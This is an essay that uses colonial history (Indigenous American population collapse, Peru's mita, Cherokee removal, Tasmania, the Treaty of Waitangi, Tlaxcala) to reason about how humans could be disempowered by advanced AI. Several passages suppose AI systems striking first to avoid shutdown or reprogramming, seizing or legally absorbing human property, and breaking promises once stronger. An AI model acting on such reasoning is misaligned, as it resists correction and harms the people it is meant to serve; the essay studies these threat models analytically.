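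Jones (2003), in *Virgin Soils Revisited*, argues that the usual explanation for the death toll among Indigenous Americans, that they had "no immunity", combines three different claims. People may have lacked genes that protected Europeans, they may have lacked antibodies because they had not been exposed to the diseases as children, or hunger, exhaustion and stress may have weakened their immune systems. Colonisers had a great deal of control over the third factor but none over the first two. Jones thinks the share of deaths due to genes or lack of exposure is probably unknowable, but that the evidence clearly shows that a population's fate depended on its physical, economic and political circumstances. He also notes that the biological explanation can be convenient. White doctors in South Africa used it to explain tuberculosis among African miners, which drew attention away from the miners'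 living and working conditions.

*Beyond Germs* (2015), edited by Cameron, Kelton and Swedlund, extends the case to North America, citing killing, forced labour and displacement, a combination the editors call "systemic structural violence". Origins' *Early American Contagions* includes a comparison with the Union Army in the American Civil War, where about 40% of smallpox cases were fatal even though Europeans and their descendants had lived with the disease for centuries. This is good evidence that war makes disease deadlier, but weaker evidence against the importance of prior exposure, because many recruits came from isolated farms and had never been exposed to common infections either.

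Koch and colleagues still treat epidemics as the main cause of death, but the two views differ less than they seem to. An epidemic kills more people and leaves fewer children behind when it strikes people who are working in mines, fleeing, or unable to plant. Europe lost at least a third of its people to the Black Death and recovered within about two centuries, but it did so under its own governments and on its own land, while Indigenous Americans had to recover without either. Their loss of power was therefore a result of the population collapse and also part of its cause.

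### Land and forced labour

*Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, 2021) measured how much land tribes lost in what is now the contiguous United States. It matched treaties, court records, federal archives and tribes' own maps to counties, and compared the result with the tribal areas in present-day census data. The area with any recorded tribal presence fell from about 7 million square kilometres to 427,000, a loss of 93.9%. The loss was 98.9% if land used by several tribes is counted once for each of them. About 42% of the tribes have no recognised land. Among the rest, the average tribe has 2.6% of its former area, and the median tribe has 0.4%.

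These percentages are more exact than the evidence behind them. If a tribe held any territory in a county, the whole county counts as its historical land, which exaggerates the loss. Other errors understate it, because the modern figure includes large statistical areas in Oklahoma where most of the land belongs to other people, and the historical records miss some tribes altogether. These errors are far too small to change the conclusion. The remaining land is also worse in some ways. It gets about 23% less rain and is less likely to lie over oil and gas, although Farrell and colleagues found mixed results for its suitability for farming. A people that loses nearly all its land also loses the tax base, food supply and room to grow that it would need to regain power.

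In Peru the Spaniards mainly wanted labour. From 1573 to 1812, the colonial government made more than 200 communities send a seventh of their adult men to work in the silver mines of Potosí and the mercury mines of Huancavelica. This system, the *mita*, adapted an Inca labour duty. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010), the economist Melissa Dell compared districts just inside and just outside the *mita* boundary, along a stretch where the two sides had similar terrain and ethnic make-up. Because little else changed abruptly at the boundary, she could attribute differences in living standards there to the *mita*. Households inside the boundary consume about 25% less today, and stunted growth among children is around six percentage points more common.

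She argues that colonial officials kept large private estates out of the *mita* districts because estate owners would have competed with the mines for workers. Outside the boundary, estate owners later pressed for roads, and the people around them gained access to markets. The study compares two groups of conquered people, so it can't show how Peru would have fared without Spain. It does show that an institution can keep doing harm for two centuries after its abolition, including under an independent government.

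### What it is worth to be needed

The Australian historian Patrick Wolfe explained the difference between these kinds of colony in *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006). Colonisers who live off local labour have to keep the local population alive and working. Settlers who want land find the same people in the way, and can kill, expel or absorb them. This pressure continues long after the fighting stops, which is why Wolfe calls invasion "a structure not an event". His best evidence is how Americans classified people by race. A child with any known African ancestor counted as Black, which under slavery gave owners more workers. But the descendants of Native people stopped counting as Native after enough intermarriage, which left fewer people with a claim to land.

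The division is less clean than Wolfe makes it. Cattle stations in northern Australia relied on Aboriginal workers well into the twentieth century, and white South Africans wanted both African land and African labour. But the division helps explain why Peru and Australia had such different demographic histories.

Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument about AI. States have relied on their citizens for taxes, work and soldiers, which has given even self-interested rulers reasons to educate people and extend their rights. They think this dependence may matter more than elections, the more visible form of influence. If AI systems did the work and the fighting, a state could fund itself by taxing AI companies and would have little reason to keep its citizens represented. In both this argument and Wolfe's, people are in danger once those with power no longer need them, though the parallel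 is an inference, since Wolfe wrote about colonies.

Colonizers could depend on a population's labor without giving it any power. Spain badly needed Andean workers, so it forced them into the mines under the *mita*. Slaveholders also needed the people they enslaved. Being needed kept a population in existence, but it gave people influence only when they could refuse to cooperate, as people in India did in the twentieth century. If that is right, AI could weaken people's position well before it replaced them, by making strikes and other refusals easier to monitor or break.

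Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which they may live well while losing influence. Their example of relative disempowerment is Indigenous culture in North America today, which they describe as in some ways "more vibrant and expressive than ever", with new tools for making art and stronger ties between tribes, but marginal within modern states. The example shows that a culture can flourish without much power, but it is a poor guide to how relative disempowerment comes about, because these peoples first went through absolute disempowerment. Their cultural revival came after hunger, confinement and the loss of almost all their land, and followed decades of campaigning for rights.

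### What Indigenous peoples have regained

The US census counted about 237,000 Native Americans in 1900. In 2020, 9.7 million people identified as American Indian or Alaska Native, alone or together with another race. Births account for only part of the increase, since many people who would once have called themselves white now report Native ancestry. Tribes have also regained some powers of government. Under a 1975 federal law, many now run their own schools, clinics and police with federal money.

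The most striking legal gain was *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), in which the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that Congress had never abolished the Muscogee (Creek) reservation, which covers much of Tulsa. The state therefore could not prosecute Native Americans for major crimes there. Oklahoma's courts then applied the same reasoning to other tribes, which meant that most of the eastern half of the state was reservation land. The rulings did not transfer ownership of any private land. In 2021 Oklahoma's criminal appeals court refused to reopen convictions that were already final, and in *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022) the Supreme Court let states prosecute non-Native people for crimes against Native people on reservations.

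The *McGirt* majority also accepted that Congress could still abolish the reservation by passing a law that clearly said so. The Muscogee won back real authority, but a legislature elected almost entirely by other people can change its terms. Kulveit and colleagues warn of an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence. That phrase roughly fits the loss of full independence in the settler colonies, but indigenous peoples there have been able to recover some power. The Muscogee did so because the United States had made them written promises and judges were willing to enforce those promises 150 years later. People who had lost power to AI systems would need similar promises to appeal to, and someone willing to enforce them.

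## When stronger powers traded, made treaties or took everything

Colonization is a guide to AI only if the much stronger party wants what the weaker one has and would gain more by taking it than by buying it. Some critics of the comparison deny the first condition, because settlers wanted land, whereas an AI has no desire for land or food and acts only when people ask it to. The usual reply is that almost any goal requires resources. *How does the circle grow exactly* describes two agents who meet in the wilderness, one of which wants art and babies and the other paperclips, but both want the same materials. An AI with a large project would need electricity, chips and somewhere to put data centres, even if it didn't value land for its own sake.

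But Europeans could not always easily take what they wanted from Native peoples, and for long periods they traded for it. In *The Middle Ground* (1991), the historian Richard White describes how French and then British officials around the Great Lakes gave gifts and followed Native customs of diplomacy for more than a century because they needed furs and allies. This ended after the War of 1812, when the United States no longer had a serious rival in the region and settlers' demand for land outweighed the demand for furs.

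### The case that robbery would cost too much

In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), Guive Assadi argues that taking human property would be expensive even for AI systems that could easily win a fight. Assadi works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs. He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska, whose wealth he puts at about $1 trillion, when they could amend the constitution and would win a war. He thinks they hold back mainly because everyone else would fear being next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing. His historical example is Soviet Russia from 1918 to 1921, where the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned food, and the economy collapsed, though they were also fighting a civil war.

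Assadi therefore wants the law to let advanced AI systems earn wages and own property. An AI tempted to rob humans would then have to consider that more capable AIs might later rob it. He thinks this would protect humans even if they no longer did any useful work and lived off rents and shares.

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), make a similar proposal for a different reason. They think current law puts humans and AI systems with conflicting goals in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, each side does better by attacking, although both would prefer peace. A company would want to shut down or reprogram an AI with the wrong goals, so the AI would have a reason to strike first. Small, enforceable contracts would help keep the peace, because an attacker would lose the gains from all later trade. A peace treaty would not be enforceable, because nobody would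 be left to sue after a breach.

This only works while humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect that to last longer than many people think, since even an AI that was better at everything might find its time too valuable to spend on some tasks. Assadi's argument works even if humans have nothing to sell, but it requires many AIs, because a single AI that could do everything itself would have nobody to fear. He puts the chance of a "software intelligence explosion", the sudden self-improvement that might produce such an AI, at 5% to 10%.

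### Who has to be afraid

Assadi thinks people exaggerate how often conquerors took everything. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, he pointed out that Aztec royals became Spanish nobles and that the rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands throughout British rule in India.

India's history supports his argument quite well. The British annexed several Indian states in the 1840s and 1850s, and their seizure of Awadh in 1856 helped cause the rebellion of 1857. Many of the soldiers who rebelled came from Awadh. In 1858 Britain promised to respect the remaining princes' rights, and it largely gave up annexing their states. The British held back because the people who feared being next included soldiers and princes whose help they needed to govern.

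The removal of the Cherokees is harder for Assadi to explain. In his account, Thomas Jefferson wanted Native peoples to take up modern farming so that they would need less land and could give up the rest. The policy was working until Andrew Jackson abandoned it, partly out of racism and partly because the government couldn't keep settlers off Cherokee land. Assadi considers this a mistake even on selfish grounds, because tribes farther west learned not to trust American promises.

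Historians see more continuity between the two presidents. In 1802 Jefferson's government promised Georgia that it would extinguish Native land title in the state. The next year he wrote privately that he would be glad to see influential Native men run up debts at government trading posts, because they would then pay with land. In *Jefferson and the Indians* (1999), Anthony Wallace calls Jefferson an architect of removal.

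The Cherokees did most of what Jefferson had asked. By 1830 they had commercial farms, a written constitution and a newspaper, and their richest families owned Black slaves. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia gave the land away by lottery anyway, and in 1838 the U.S. Army began driving out about 16,000 Cherokees, of whom perhaps 4,000 died.

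Assadi is right that removal harmed Americans too. The war to expel the Seminoles from Florida lasted seven years and killed about 1,500 American soldiers. But Claudio Saunt's *Unworthy Republic* (2020) shows how much southern planters and their northern financiers stood to gain. By 1860, Alabama and Mississippi, which included much of the former Creek, Choctaw and Chickasaw country, grew about two-fifths of American cotton. The people who pushed for removal got much of the profit and suffered little of the harm, so removal could have been rational for them even if it left the country worse off.

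Removal also didn't make white landowners afraid for their own property. They saw themselves as different from the Cherokees, and they were right that the government wouldn't take their land too. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court had explained that European powers agreed to respect one another's claims in America to avoid fighting over them. Under the ruling, Native peoples kept a right to occupy their land but could sell it only to the government. Europeans had made property fairly secure among themselves without extending the same security to anyone else.

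Filan thinks AIs could do the same. If humans produced nothing, AIs could exclude them from property rights and keep those rights for everyone who was still useful. Assadi replied that most AIs would expect to become obsolete one day, so they would not want a rule that the useless lose their property. This is his best answer, because white Georgians could take Cherokee land without fearing that they would later lose their own for the same reason. But it assumes that AIs would take property from anyone who was no longer useful. If they took it only from humans, obsolete AIs would keep theirs.

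Filan also worried that property rights are hard to restore once someone has broken them. He supposed that each AI had perhaps a 0.5% chance of starting to take human property. With 100 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would start is about 39%. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but thought the other AIs might police the offender, as he believes the United States should have policed its settlers.

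The argument is weakest when the stronger side takes only part of what the weaker side has. Assadi says Jefferson's plan might have left the Cherokees with a tenth of their land, through sales he calls "semi-coerced". When Filan asked, Assadi agreed that the plan was economically rational. People could therefore lose most of what they own without anyone making the kind of mistake that Assadi thinks self-interest would prevent.

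### Tasmania

Tasmania is Assadi's most plausible case of a total expropriation that benefited the colonizers. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost technologies. He repeats a claim that the Tasmanians had forgotten how to make fire, though he acknowledges that this is disputed. He says negotiation was impossible because there were no Tasmanian authorities to negotiate with.

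The colonists did profit, since they wanted the island's grasslands for sheep, but historians give good reasons to doubt the rest of his explanation. Nicholas Clements's *The Black War* (2014) describes a guerrilla war in which Aboriginal people, armed mainly with spears and clubs, killed more than 200 colonists in the 1820s and early 1830s. In 1830 the governor, George Arthur, sent about 2,200 men in a line across the settled districts to drive the Aboriginal people out, but the operation captured only two of them.

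Negotiation was more successful. Arthur's envoy, George Augustus Robinson, travelled through the bush with Aboriginal companions and, at the end of 1831, persuaded the main bands still resisting to stop fighting. Henry Reynolds argues in *Fate of a Free People* (1995) that they did so under an agreement. Survivors said the same in an 1846 petition to Queen Victoria, writing that they had not been taken prisoner but had given up their country freely after defending it. The government had sent them to Flinders Island, where most of the exiles died, many of respiratory diseases. Arthur later called it "a fatal error" that the British had made no treaty when they first settled Tasmania.

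Assadi told Filan that the Tasmanians were "pretty much extinct", apart from a small population descended from seal hunters and Aboriginal women. Those families kept a community alive, and about 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal in the 2021 census. The colonists could have negotiated with the Tasmanians from the start, but they had little reason to while they could take the land without giving anything in return.

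### Australia and New Zealand

In *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, a layperson's account that draws partly on conversations with AI models, Zabel considers why Britain treated Māori somewhat better than Aboriginal Australians, with whom it made no treaty. She credits Māori muskets and fortifications, a denser farming population, and chiefs the British could negotiate with. It also helped that by 1840 the treatment of Aboriginal Australians had become a scandal in Britain, and a humanitarian movement wanted to avoid repeating it.

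The legal historian Stuart Banner gives a similar explanation in *Possessing the Pacific* (2007), and adds that first impressions were hard to correct. James Cook and the naturalist Joseph Banks had reported that Australia was thinly populated by people who did not farm and would put up little resistance. By the time officials learned otherwise, too many settlers' land titles depended on the mistake to correct it easily. In 1835 the colonist John Batman tried to buy land around present-day Melbourne from Aboriginal elders, and the governor declared the deal void.

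In 1840 New Zealand had perhaps 80,000 Māori and 2,000 settlers. The English text of that year's Treaty of Waitangi used the word "sovereignty" where the Māori text used *kāwanatanga*, or governorship. Māori could also fight well. At Gate Pā in 1864, about 230 defenders in trenches and bunkers repelled an assault by a British force of some 1,700.

None of this protected their land for long. In the 1860s the government confiscated more than a million hectares. From 1865 a Native Land Court turned shared ownership into titles that individuals could sell or lose to debt. In 1877 a judge called the treaty "a simple nullity". The Māori share of the North Island fell from about 80% in 1860 to 40% in 1890.

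The treaty became useful again a century later. In 1975 Parliament created the Waitangi Tribunal to investigate breaches, and in 1985 it allowed claims going back to 1840. The settlements have included apologies, land and money, although the money is usually a small fraction of what the tribes lost. In 2014 the Tribunal found that the first chiefs to sign had not ceded sovereignty, a conclusion the government does not accept.

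Australia had no treaty to revive, so Eddie Mabo and other Torres Strait Islanders won the 1992 ruling on native title by persuading the High Court to reject *terra nullius*, the doctrine that the land had belonged to nobody. Courts have since recognised native title over roughly 40% of Australia, whereas Māori own only about 6% of New Zealand. But most of the Australian land is remote, and the rights are often limited to uses such as hunting and ceremony. The New Zealand treaty helped Māori bring claims against the government later much more than it helped them keep their land at the time.

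### Allying early

Zabel advises a weaker party to stay united, adopt the stronger side's technology quickly, learn its language and factions, and make clear that a fight would badly hurt the stronger side, preferably without starting one. Even with hindsight, she found it hard to say what the Mexica should have done. Killing Cortés might have given them time or provoked a worse attack. Because he had come without royal approval, the next expedition might also have behaved quite differently.

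A commenter on Zabel's post thought that allying with the Spaniards early was clearly the best choice. She replied that the Spaniards wanted gold and forced labour more than trade, and that the Mexica could not easily tell how much weight Spaniards gave to law.

Tlaxcala is a fair test of the commenter's advice, although it fought Cortés before joining him. According to the American Historical Association's *Divisions and Conflicts between the Tlaxcalans and the Mexicas*, Tlaxcala's leaders were split. Xicotencatl the Elder saw Cortés as a potential ally, while his son wanted to fight. The father prevailed, and the son was later executed for treason.

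Kokotajlo later said his claim that Spain broke its treaties with its allies "may have been fake news". His doubt was reasonable, since the Crown promised in 1535 never to hand Tlaxcala over to a private lord and broadly kept that promise. In *La República de Los Indios*, Ocon credits the province's autonomy to its leaders, who appealed to one colonial authority after another and worked Catholicism into their own culture.

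Mexico News Daily's *Tlaxcala’s role in the Conquest led to ongoing cultural repercussions* describes the Tlaxcalans' repeated struggles to make officials recognise their rights. The University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico* exhibition includes part of a painted history that Tlaxcala sent to the Crown with a request for exemption from tribute. In practice, the province still had to deliver maize every year.

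The neighbouring town of Huejotzingo also joined Cortés, without fighting him first. In 1560 its council wrote to the king that it had received no such favours and that tribute was ruining its people. Allying early was therefore not enough to secure good treatment, and it would probably have brought Tlaxcala less if every other town had done the same.

### Why promises fail when power shifts

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a bargaining model that the political scientist James Fearon published in 1995. In the model, two parties can divide something valuable or fight for a chance to win all of it. Because war destroys resources, there is always some division that both would prefer to fighting. They may still fight if they disagree about who would win, or if one can't trust the other to keep the bargain.

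Suppose a people holds land worth 1 and has a 0.4 chance of winning a war over it. Each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins, so war is worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to the people holding the land. The stronger party offers to leave them 0.3 of the land for good. Later, their chance of winning falls to 0.05.

| | Now | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker people's chance of winning | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Value of fighting to them | 0.3 | −0.05 |
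| Value of fighting to the stronger party | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Value to the stronger party of keeping the promise | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The stronger party prefers to keep the promise at first, because keeping it yields 0.7 and fighting would yield only 0.5. Later, fighting would yield 0.85, so it would prefer to break the promise. It may not have to fight, because by then the weaker people would do better to surrender everything than to go to war.

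If the weaker people can see this coming, they may have a reason to fight early. Suppose only a tenth of the land's value comes before the balance shifts. Even if the stronger party left them all of the land until then, they would get only 0.1, and perhaps nothing afterwards, whereas fighting now is worth 0.3.

Real treaties followed this pattern. The United States guaranteed the Cherokees their remaining land in 1791, the same year a Native confederacy in Ohio killed more than 600 American soldiers. Britain signed the Treaty of Waitangi when Māori vastly outnumbered settlers. Neither guarantee held once the balance of power had changed.

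Goldstein expects AI to make this problem worse, because its capabilities may keep growing and sometimes jump. One of his remedies is to cap those increases. A commenter on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* objects that models of war rarely predict war as the normal outcome, even between very unequal parties. That is true, but in this example the weaker side could have to give up everything for peace.

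In Assadi's argument, whoever breaks the promise also loses from the damage to everyone's trust in property. In the example, the stronger party would have to lose more than 0.15 in this way to be deterred from war. If the weaker people would surrender without fighting, that loss would have to be more than 0.3, because robbery would then not involve the losses of a war.

### Growing up inside the law

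Assadi and Filan expect that the gap between AIs and humans may one day be as large as the one Assadi sees in Tasmania. Assadi thinks the outcome could still be different, because settlers arrived with their own law, while AIs would by then have spent a long time working and trading under human law. He gives the example of Amazon and a man selling ice cream on a beach. Amazon doesn't seize the man's stall, even though he may never understand its software or corporate structure.

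The Cherokees had treaties with the United States and won in its highest court but still lost their land, so sharing a legal system is not enough to protect property. Property can also be taken legally. New Zealand's Native Land Court gave buyers valid titles to Māori land. An American law of 1887 divided tribal land into individual plots and opened much of the rest to settlers, and by 1934 Native landholdings had fallen from 138 million acres to 48 million. Other landowners did not conclude that their own land was at risk. Similarly, AIs could come to own most human property through debts, taxes or one-sided bargains while still respecting property rights in general.

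Unlike colonised peoples, humans start out in control of both the courts and the AI systems. The bargaining model suggests that humans should settle the terms before the balance of power shifts, and that they should not rely on those terms afterwards unless the AI systems have a reason besides goodwill to keep them, such as something to lose by breaking them.

Assadi expects AIs to end up with most of the world's property whatever humans do, because AIs will earn higher wages and invest them. Humans could keep everything they own and still be disempowered. In 1937 *Time* magazine called the Nizam of Hyderabad the richest man in the world, but Britain controlled his state's foreign policy.
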